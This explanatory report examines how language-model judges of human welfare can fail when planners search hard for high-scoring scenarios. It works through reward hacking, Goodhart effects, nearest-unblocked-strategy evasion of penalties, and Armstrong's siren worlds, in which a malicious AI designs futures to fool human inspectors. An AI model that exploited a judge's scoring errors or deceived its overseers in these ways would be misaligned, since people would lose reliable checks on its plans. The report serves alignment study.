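# Stress-testing language models' judgments of human welfare against optimized scenarios

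## What is being tested when a language model judges human welfare?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can compare situations by how good they are for the people in them, and their answers on everyday cases are usually sensible. Suppose a researcher describes two futures for a coastal town. In one, the town has built a sea wall, the clinic has reopened and families who left have started to come back. In the other, incomes are higher, but the tap water makes people ill and a curfew keeps them indoors after dark. A current model will rate the first future higher and give reasons that most people would accept. Now suppose a second program writes ten thousand futures for the same town, has the same model score each one on the same question, and keeps the one with the highest score. A stress test of welfare judgment is meant to determine whether this future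 scored highest because it would be very good for the townspeople or because of a mistake in the model's scoring.

Researchers already run the two-futures comparison on many pairs of outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked language models to compare outcomes from a list of 50, which included money gained and lost, deaths averted and years of life added in seven regions of the world, animal welfare, and world events. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues used 510 outcomes; the shorter list made it possible to test all 1,225 pairs in each of five deployment contexts. The researchers report that context changes a model's preferences, so the test always measures a model together with its instructions. However, people chose all 50 outcomes, so the rankings are evidence about cases that somebody thought worth asking about, and a search may find very different ones.

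### The basic terms

A language-model judge is a language model used to score or compare outcomes, plans or texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: scoring a single text, say from 1 to 10; choosing between two texts; and scoring a text against a reference answer. The third format mostly can't be used to judge welfare, because nobody has a reference answer for a good future.

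A reward model does a similar job in a different way. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and use those preferences to train a model that gives any text a single score. If people consistently prefer replies that comfort a bereaved user to replies that lecture, comforting replies will score higher. Either kind of system is a welfare judge when its users want the score to reflect how good an outcome is for the people in it.

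A planner is a system that searches over courses of action and picks the one with the highest predicted score. For example, a planner for a care home might draft four plans, which a welfare judge scores out of 10: more night staff (7), a garden (7.5), a minibus for family visits (8), and a regime under which every resident reports contentment at every hour of the day (9.5). Picking the highest-scoring of the four is called best-of-4. In general, best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a search by random draws in which the reward model (here, the judge) only reranks, so it affects which candidate is kept but not how the planner writes them.

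Search pressure is the strength of this selection. The simplest measure is the number of candidates, which might be 4 or 10,000. When developers instead train the planner on the judge's score, there is no such count, but they can measure how far the planner's outputs have moved from those it produced before training, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The judge's own score cannot show whether the care-home plan deserved its 9.5. Checking that takes a reference verdict, a judgment people have better reason to trust. For example, a panel of nurses might read the whole plan, ask where the contentment comes from, and learn that the kitchen puts sedatives in the evening meal. In the terms of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), the judge's score is the proxy reward and the more trusted quantity is the true or "gold" reward.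 The paper describes a pattern that recurs in practice, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy as search pressure grows, then falls past some threshold while the proxy keeps rising. The stretch beyond the threshold is called overoptimization.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, studied selection by a flawed score using a simulated robot arm. A controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movement, a checker simulated each one for five control steps and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. The researchers planted errors in the checker's predictions and used an error-free copy as the reference. On a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the error-free score of the same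 chosen movements fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. They chose that task because it shows the effect clearly. Over all 60 test cases, the flawed checkers helped, raising safe completion from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates, compared with 49.8% for the error-free checker. Selecting by a flawed score can therefore improve results on average and still lead to bad choices in particular cases.

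### Edge instantiation

The worry that a search for human happiness would produce strange results predates language models. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned as the values of more intelligent ones. Hibbard saw part of the danger and warned in the same article against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

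On a mailing list in May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's goal, and that this fault would not show until the machine had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that any truly intelligent mind would learn and act on a rich model of happiness that ties it to family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. By 2006 the example had changed to a galaxy tiled with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to run a galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

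Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that telling a human smile from a molecular smiley is easy but does not solve the problem. Its training examples are smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. No molecular smiley is among them, so a rule that counts one as a smile fits the labels perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes it. People reject the first rule because of everything else they care about, most of which never entered the labelling. The essay then grants Hibbard a flawless concept of a human smile and argues that this would not help either, since a powerful enough machine could wire human faces into permanent smiles, which the recognizer would correctly classify as smiles.

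Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article on a website about AI alignment, generalizes the example. When someone writes a scoring rule that seems to favour an ordinary outcome they have in mind, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, where it looks to people like a very unnatural instance of what they meant, or no instance at all. The article calls this tendency edge instantiation. For example, a fixed amount of matter yields the most smiling faces when each is as small as possible, so maximizing the number of faces also minimizes their size, even though size is not part of the rule. In a statement quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result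 may be terrible if people care about one of those. Maximization produces odd results systematically, whereas vagueness in the word "smile" alone would produce them only now and then.

Arbital's other example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the water in contact with the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. The owner then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays under the limit but builds helpers, which build more helpers, and the workplace floods again. Next, the owner caps the score, giving 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less. Extra water no longer adds to the score, but helpers that keep refilling the cauldron raise the probability that it is full from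 99.9% to 99.99%, which raises the agent's expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

The 50-kilogram rule fails for a reason that Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains with the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each penalty rules out one plan but doesn't change the scoring rule that ranked it first, so the AI next picks a plan that has the same high-scoring property and falls just outside the ban. The argument applies only when the AI is searching through options, the space of options is too rich for anyone to list, and the programmers have no complete statement of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square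 works because anyone can check the other eight squares.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the article that a system which maximizes something and subtracts ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed" anyway, so sensible people would not build one. The two then agreed that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. The same question is central for welfare judges, but there the answer depends partly on whoever deploys the judge, since they decide what to connect to it.

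These arguments all rest on imagined cases, and Arbital labels the claim a hypothesis. The cases also assume a crude scorer, such as a smile detector or a water gauge. A present-day language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about drugs, dignity and freedom, and if asked to rate a galaxy of molecular smileys, it will give a low score. Hibbard's forecast of a rich, learned idea of happiness has held up well on that point, and the famous examples no longer work as tests. We don't know whether a model would give a high score to some other extreme that nobody has thought to write down.

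### Knowing, scoring and acting

Much of the later dispute conflates three questions: whether the model has learned what people value, whether its scores stay accurate when an optimizer searches for high-scoring scenarios, and whether the model acts on what it has learned.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) came closest to separating the ability to judge outcomes from caring about them. It argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already answered ethical questions reasonably and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. It proposed that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". Barnett added that this would leave open how to make an AI care about that function. Yudkowsky's side of the dispute also emphasized caring. A May 2024 preface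 to Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* states that the essay was about how much one would have to get into a superintelligence for it to want the right things, and had never been about what it could not understand.

Barnett's essay defines the task as specifying a function that a machine can optimize safely, but its evidence for optimism is GPT-4's answers to questions that people happened to ask. Those answers don't show whether the model's judgment would hold up under a search for scenarios it rates highly, which is a separate question from whether it can judge welfare or would act on its judgments. Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level judgment is too low a standard, and called a higher one unreasonable. But people's judgment also has its good record mainly on cases that nobody designed to exploit it, so matching human judgment leaves open how reliably either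 a person or a model would pick the best of ten thousand candidate scenarios.

In the care home example, the three questions can easily have different answers. A model may explain, when asked, that secretly sedating residents wrongs them, yet give 9.5 to a forty-page plan that arranges the sedation in its kitchen schedule. Neither its explanation nor its score would settle how it would act if it ran the home itself. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI's good behaviour today is fairly weak evidence of how it will behave once it has far more options. The rest of this report examines whether the score remains reliable when a search looks for plans that maximize it.

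### Filter or target

How much search a welfare judge must withstand depends on how it is used. A city might have a planner draft bus timetables to save fuel, then use the judge to filter out any that would strand hospital patients. Or it might ask the planner for the timetable with the highest welfare score, which makes the judge's score the target of the search. The judge's errors matter in both cases, but only the planner maximizing the score tends to pick timetables that the judge overrates, because those are among the timetables with high scores.

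Using a judge to filter options is safer than searching for options it rates highly, but a filter can still fail. Khattar and colleagues tested something close to a filter on decisions saved from runs with 75 candidates. For each decision, they applied a rule that discards every movement the checker predicts to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the best predicted progress on the task. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions where the rule picked a movement that passed the check but would break a safety constraint rose from 95 with the first 5 candidates to 161 with all 75. Part of the rise may be due to the researchers leaving out decisions where no candidate passed, since those become rarer as the number of candidates grows. Still, a filter continues to miss things when the search behind it gets harder, and a rule that uses only the filter's predictions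 cannot catch what it missed. A filter can also become a search target in practice. If the bus planner redrafts each rejected timetable until one passes, it has begun to search against the judge.

### The description and the outcome

A welfare judge receives only a written description of a future, so a wrong score can come from the description rather than the judge. The care-home plan may get its 9.5 because the summary mentions contentment and leaves out the sedatives, in which case the score is reasonable given the facts supplied. Or the plan may state the sedation openly and still get 9.5, which means the judge is wrong about what is good for old people. Adding the missing fact and asking again distinguishes the two cases. If the score then drops sharply, the omission caused the error.

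The older examples differ in where the error lies. In the robot study, the scoring rule stayed the same and the planted errors affected only the predictions, so the robot went wrong by acting on false descriptions of what its movements would do. In Yudkowsky's case of the permanently wired faces, the description is accurate because every face is smiling, and the error is in valuing smiles. A planner that writes its own descriptions can exploit either weakness, and it has especially wide freedom in choosing the wording. A tester can measure the effect of wording by fixing one outcome, letting the planner rewrite only the description of it, and recording how much the score rises. The rewriting leaves nobody in the described future better off, so any rise that comes from wording alone, without new facts, is error.

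## Why can hard search break a judgment that is right on ordinary cases?

A welfare judge can score nearly every scenario sensibly and still badly misjudge the one a search selects. How often that happens depends on the kind of errors the judge makes, and random noise is the mildest kind.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described how noise affects selection before AI researchers had to deal with it. When an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that project is on average worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are each worth exactly zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation one, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option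 should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. The gap shrinks when the options' true values lie further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this last result after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern held.

The same arithmetic applies to a welfare judge. Suppose a planner writes scenarios for a care home, and their true values, V, follow a standard normal distribution: the average is 0, about two-thirds lie within one point of it, and about one in 370 lies more than three points away. The judge's score is U = V + X, where the error X is also standard normal and has nothing to do with V. Score and true value then have a correlation of 0.71, so this is a fairly good judge. The result of picking the best of 1,000 follows in three steps:

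1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.
3. V and X have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each supplies half of it. The winner is worth about 2.3.

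The winner's score is twice its true value, but more search still finds better candidates. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a score of about 5.4 and a true value of 2.7. With 100,000 candidates, those figures rise to about 6.2 and 3.1.

Researchers can correct for this kind of error with Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to beat for that reason. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same scenario wins. To choose better, researchers have to reduce the error. Averaging four scorings with independent errors would raise the true value of the top-scoring scenario out of 1,000 from about 2.3 to 2.9.

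### One flawed scenario in ten thousand

The next case is the same, except that one scenario in 10,000 contains something the judge badly overrates, such as the sedatives that keep every resident content. A scenario with this flaw has a true value of −2, but the flaw adds 10 points to its score, so it scores about 8, give or take the usual error of about a point. Even in a pool of 10,000, the best sound scenario scores only about 5.4, so a flawed scenario wins almost every time the pool contains one.

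The winner's expected true value therefore depends on how often the pool contains a flawed scenario. Each scenario is sound with probability 0.9999, so all n are sound with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For 1,000 scenarios that is about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one flaw. The winner's expected true value is then 0.905 × 2.3 + 0.095 × (−2), or about 1.9. For 10,000 scenarios, the probability that all are sound falls to about 0.368, and the expected true value is 0.368 × 2.7 + 0.632 × (−2), or about −0.3.

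| Scenarios tried | Chance of a flawed one | True value of best sound one | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 3.1 | 9.5 | −2.0 |

The winning scenario's true value peaks when the search covers around 500 scenarios. By about 8,500 it is back to zero, so the search does no better than picking a scenario at random, and beyond that it does worse. The winning score keeps rising throughout, which makes this a small model of overoptimization.

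The flaw would barely show up in ordinary tests. Across random scenarios, it lowers the correlation between score and true value from 0.707 to about 0.705. A tester who reads 1,000 random scenarios has a 90% chance of seeing none that expose it.

The rate of one in 10,000 depends on the planner as well as the judge. If training on the judge's score led the planner to write flawed scenarios one time in 100, a search over just 100 candidates would include at least one flawed scenario 63% of the time.

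### Thin and heavy tails

Noise without any special flaw can also defeat a search if very large errors are common enough. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. Standard normal errors have a thin tail, so an error above 8 is about 50 billion times rarer than an error above 4. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, an error above 8 is only eight times rarer than one above 4, and an error above 16 is only eight times rarer again. A distribution like this, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, is called heavy-tailed.

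Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also write the score as true value plus an independent error, keep only the candidates above some threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no ceiling, the expected true value of the remaining candidates also grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected true value falls back to that of a random candidate. An extreme score then most likely comes from a single enormous error, and because the error is independent of true value, a scenario with an enormous error is no better on average than any other. The result depends on how the two tails compare. If true value and error had the same heavy-tailed distribution, true value would still make up half of a very high score on average, by the symmetry used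 above.

Developers who train a model on a reward model's score usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, hoping that the reward model's scores are reliable near that starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every output the same probability as before. In the paper's best-known result, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some trained model can reach any average score, however high, with arbitrarily little divergence.

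Suppose the starting model's average score is 0 and its chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so a score above 1,000 comes up once in a billion replies. If such replies are made to appear once in 100 and the other replies are left alone, the average score rises by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.15. If replies that score above a million are instead made to appear once in 100,000, the average also rises by at least 10, but at a divergence of only about 0.0003. Users would notice no improvement, since nearly all the replies are the same as before. The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent, however, loosening the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

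They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one small and one with about seven billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 strings written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit. Using the best string it found in 1% of replies would add only about 0.026 to the average score, at a divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

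*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already recorded overoptimization in reward models, although thin-tailed errors should have made it less of a concern. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent in practice, which can matter a great deal. In their example, a judge scores very good and very bad futures perfectly and makes errors only on middling ones, those with true values between −1 and 1. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, so they are thin-tailed, and they average zero at every level of true value. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling future with an error of nine points or more than from a future that is really worth 10. As search finds higher and higher scores, the expected true value of the high scorers therefore levels off at about 1, the top of the middling range.

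El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where too much optimization is useless for the true goal from cases where it is harmful, and prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed, independent error makes search useless, while the one-in-10,000 flaw makes it harmful, because the scenarios that contain the flaw are also bad.

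The errors of a judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because none can exceed nine points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. The limit helps less against a rare flaw, because a search for the highest score will pick a plan with hidden sedatives if that plan scores 10 and the honest plans score 8 or 9.

### Goodhart's law

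Goodhart's law describes how measures fail under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A popular later version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

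*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Among 1,000 staffing plans for a care home, the one with the highest score is probably good, but the judge has probably also overrated some detail of it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A judge may have learned from ordinary lives that people who see more of their families are happier. A search that relies on this pattern could arrive at a home where relatives sit at every bedside for sixteen hours a day. The learned rule may have been a simplification that was good enough within the usual range, or the world may work differently beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as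 optimization gets stronger. More examples of ordinary lives would reduce the judge's random error but do little to prevent this failure, since they don't include the extremes.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Residents who garden may be happier only because good health both lets them garden and cheers them up. A plan that sends everyone to garden then raises the measure without making anyone healthier or happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

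*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A company bidding to run the home could find out which phrases raise the judge's score and fill its proposal with them, without changing the care it intends to provide. Such a party can exploit any of the other mechanisms and deliberately look for the judge's weak points.

### Variables left out of the objective

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) gives the warning quoted earlier, that optimization often pushes omitted variables to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, propose competition for resources as a mechanism. Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but score it only on revenue and engagement.

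The same model works for a care home. Let the residents' welfare be the sum of four goods: health, comfort, company and freedom. Money and staff time are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and each extra unit of a good uses more of these resources than the last. The judge's score counts only health and comfort, and the planner gradually moves resources towards whatever raises that score.

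| Stage | Health | Comfort | Company | Freedom | Score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are an improvement because the home had neglected health and comfort. The later ones leave the residents worse off than they were at the start. Company and freedom fall to zero, even though the score doesn't penalize them, because any staff time spent on them could raise health or comfort a little more.

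Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in a model like this, if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum. They note that this alone need not be a disaster, but their stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimization pushes total welfare below any given level. Roughly, the omitted goods must be able to fall far enough, and gains elsewhere must not be able to make up for the loss. They also show that people can do better by revising the score at intervals as the allocation changes than by fixing it once.

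A language-model judge is unlikely to ignore freedom altogether, but it may trade freedom against comfort at the wrong rate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study scores that rise with everything people care about and differ from human values only in such trade-offs. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant and has learned to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some scores that rise with both are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction has collapsed.

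The harm is limited if the score counts every good positively, because optimizing it then always leads to an efficient state, one where no good can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that such scores can push human value down to a given level only if some efficient state is that bad. In the care home above, the worst efficient state puts everything into one good, for a welfare of 10 out of a possible 20. Optimizing a judge that values all four goods therefore cannot take the residents below 10, however badly it weighs them. So failing to count freedom at all can be much worse than weighing it wrongly, at least where even the lopsided efficient states are tolerable.

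### Siren worlds

Nobody designed the errors described so far, but Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagined a case in which somebody does. Suppose people have confined a malicious superintelligent AI so tightly that it can only propose possible futures, each with an honest plan for bringing it about, which humans then inspect and approve or reject. The AI would design a "siren world", a future that looks irresistible under every check the inspectors will make but contains enormous suffering where they won't look. It could do this because any inspection is far simpler than the world it examines.

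If the malicious AI could design such a future, then that future is possible, and a search through all possible futures for the one that best passes inspection might select it even if no one intended harm.

Armstrong grants that really good futures may be far more common than siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. But he raises a further danger, which he calls marketing worlds: futures optimized entirely to seem good, with nothing in particular to hide. For example, a home where staff script every word that residents say to inspectors can outscore one whose residents are happy and free to complain, on almost any scale the inspectors use, because all of its effort goes into the score. Adding an automated check or a second visit doesn't remove the problem, because the search then looks for futures that pass those as well. The argument depends on a trade-off between what the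 inspectors can check and what they care about. Where being good is the easiest way to look good, the highest scorer may well be good.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard, for example by choosing at random among the futures that seem acceptable or taking the first one found. The flawed-scenario example shows why this can work. In a large pool, a random choice among scenarios that score above 4 picks a flawed one about 4% of the time and has an expected true value of about 2.0. That is slightly better than the best result from picking the top score, and it doesn't get worse as the pool grows. The threshold has to be moderate, because at 5 about a third of the qualifying scenarios are flawed and the expected value drops to 1.1.

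Another suggestion is to search only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, about 33 million in all. Armstrong thinks such a small set is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimizes for the inspectors' approval. The search in the earlier example went wrong with far fewer candidates because of the assumed flaw rate of one in 10,000. Neither that rate nor Armstrong's view is based on a measurement.

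### Formal results on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky argued earlier that value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized for slightly wrong values will probably contain almost nothing worthwhile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* reconstructs the reasoning in terms of extremal Goodhart. The right values and the slightly wrong ones agree over a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where they no longer agree. The option that ranks highest by the wrong values is then no better by the right ones than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

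Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it leaves out when and why the agreement breaks down. Stated so generally, it would also imply that most people's values are bad from each other's point of view. People who want the most happiness and people who want the least suffering agree about charity and theft, but if both groups pursued their goals to the extreme, the first would want a universe full of bliss and the second an empty one.

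Cross and colleagues make part of the claim precise. They call a score catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the optimization method. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. Both trains going straight is worth 0.9 to people, the two settings with one unnecessary turn are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that causes a crash is worth 0. An agent's score matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash 1.0, so a strong optimizer chooses the crash. In any finite world where no state has the maximum possible value, a single wrong entry like this is enough to make a score catastrophic. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic score must also be wrong about all of those states, with a minor exception.

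Cross and colleagues prove a starker result for worlds that vary continuously. A test can require a score to stay within a set tolerance of human value on all but a set share of cases. However small the tolerance and the share, some catastrophic score still passes. The proof takes the true value function and adds a spike at the worst state, high enough to give that state the top score and narrow enough that the score still passes the test. They stress that this shows only that such scores exist. The spike is unnatural, and they expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible score, which their model doesn't cover.

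Even a small scoring error can do damage if an agent can benefit from it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a worked example in which an agent can earn a large reward by reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. The score is right everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives one-twentieth of the final reward. An agent that maximizes its average score stays on the stepping stone forever, because it collects that smaller reward at every step. Similarly, a welfare judge that gave a little credit for saving money, on top of what the money buys, could favour a plan where people save all their lives and never spend.

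Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that low error in training does not guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that regret cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one, since a plan can fall well short of the best and still improve on the present. They also reject the worst possible outcome as a yardstick, because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do. They propose a scale that runs from the value of not deploying the agent down to the value of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, the low end would be a city replaced by a random arrangement of blocks.

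The distinction also applies to the care-home numbers, where zero is the average of the planner's scenarios and may have little to do with how the home is run today. The average winner of a search over 10,000 scenarios is worth −0.3 on this scale, so adopting it would improve a home that is now worth −1 but make a home that is now worth 1 worse.

### What the arguments assume about the error and the search

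Hard search does harm only if the flaw raises scores by a lot compared with their ordinary spread. If it added 3 points instead of 10, flawed scenarios would score about 1 and would almost never beat a best sound score of 4.6. Flawed scenarios must also have low true value. If they were worth 0 on average instead of −2, the top-scoring scenario of 100,000 would be worth about 0, about the same as a random choice. Finally, the error must persist when the judge scores the scenario again. Averaging four scorings reduces independent noise, but it doesn't remove the 10 points if the judge overrates the same passage every time.

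For the judgment to fail, the search has to reach the flawed scenarios and then take the highest score. Cross and colleagues let optimizing power grow without limit, whereas a search over 100 scenarios in the worked example finds a flawed one only 1% of the time. Whether capable agents have to search by maximizing is a separate dispute. Even for a planner that does maximize, the theorems don't establish how often it will write a scenario that a particular judge badly overrates, and the outcome depends heavily on that rate. With one flawed scenario in a million instead of one in 10,000, the highest-scoring of 100,000 scenarios would have an average true value of about 2.6 instead of −2.

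## Does good judgment on ordinary cases show that a model's idea of welfare is sound?

How often a real judge badly overrates a scenario is an empirical question, and most of the evidence about how language models understand welfare comes from ordinary cases. Models have become good at judging these, and some writers conclude that the old problem of telling a machine what people value is nearly solved. Others think that good judgment on ordinary cases is weak evidence about what a search for scenarios the model rates highly would find.

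### Which scenario is more pleasant?

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early large test dataset called ETHICS. Its utilitarianism section contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from a typical American's perspective. For example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a sour capsule of laundry detergent, and learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it at your wedding. Other workers then ranked the pairs again, and the researchers removed those with substantial disagreement, so only fairly easy cases remain.

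The researchers trained language models to give each scenario a number, U. When people prefer scenario A to scenario B, training raises σ(U(A) − U(B)), where the function σ converts any difference into a probability. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, so these results are an early record of how small models judge welfare.

The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, ranked 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.7%. A baseline that averages word meanings and ignores word order scored 67.9%, so a good part of the task requires little understanding of the situation described.

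Hendrycks and colleagues also made a harder test set by filtering out examples that a model can get right from superficial cues. ALBERT-xxlarge fell to 67.4% on it, and BERT-large fell from 74.6% to 49.1%, which is about chance. Removing easy examples inevitably lowers scores. But the filter could only choose among sentences that crowdworkers had already written, while a planner can write new ones.

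The scores themselves were the most revealing results. RoBERTa-large, which ranked 79.5% of the ordinary pairs correctly, gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. A planner that relied on these scores would choose $100,000 over $101,101. The model also scored a half-full cup well above a half-empty one, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. Ordinary pairs, which cover things like apples and first dates, would rarely expose that last mistake.

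In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models pick up an idea of wellbeing without training on human rankings of scenarios. They computed an embedding, the list of numbers in which a model encodes a text, for every training scenario. They then found the single direction along which the embeddings differed most and scored each scenario by its position along it. They used human rankings only to determine which end was pleasant and where to set the threshold. With an OpenAI embedding model, this method ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, almost matching BERT-large, which had been trained on all the rankings. The best result with 300 directions was 81.84%.

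This accuracy is decent evidence that ordinary text teaches models something about what people enjoy. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the dataset consists of scenarios that differ in pleasantness, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such examples is itself a form of supervision. The accuracy was also measured only on the crowdworkers' scenarios, which cover a limited stretch of a direction in embedding space that goes on indefinitely. It therefore doesn't show what kind of text a search would find furthest along that direction.

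Accuracy has since risen. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 result of 88% on ETHICS for GPT-4 with careful prompting, and current models would presumably do better. However, even a perfect score would not rule out a flaw as rare as the one in the care-home example. If a model ranked all 4,808 pairs in the ordinary test correctly, the usual 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 3/4,808, or about 6 in 10,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the model would have to rank about 30,000 pairs without a mistake, and those pairs would have to resemble what the planner writes.

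A model may also judge welfare better for some people than for others. The ETHICS rankings reflect an American point of view, and *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that models can predict well-being, but more accurately in some places than in others.

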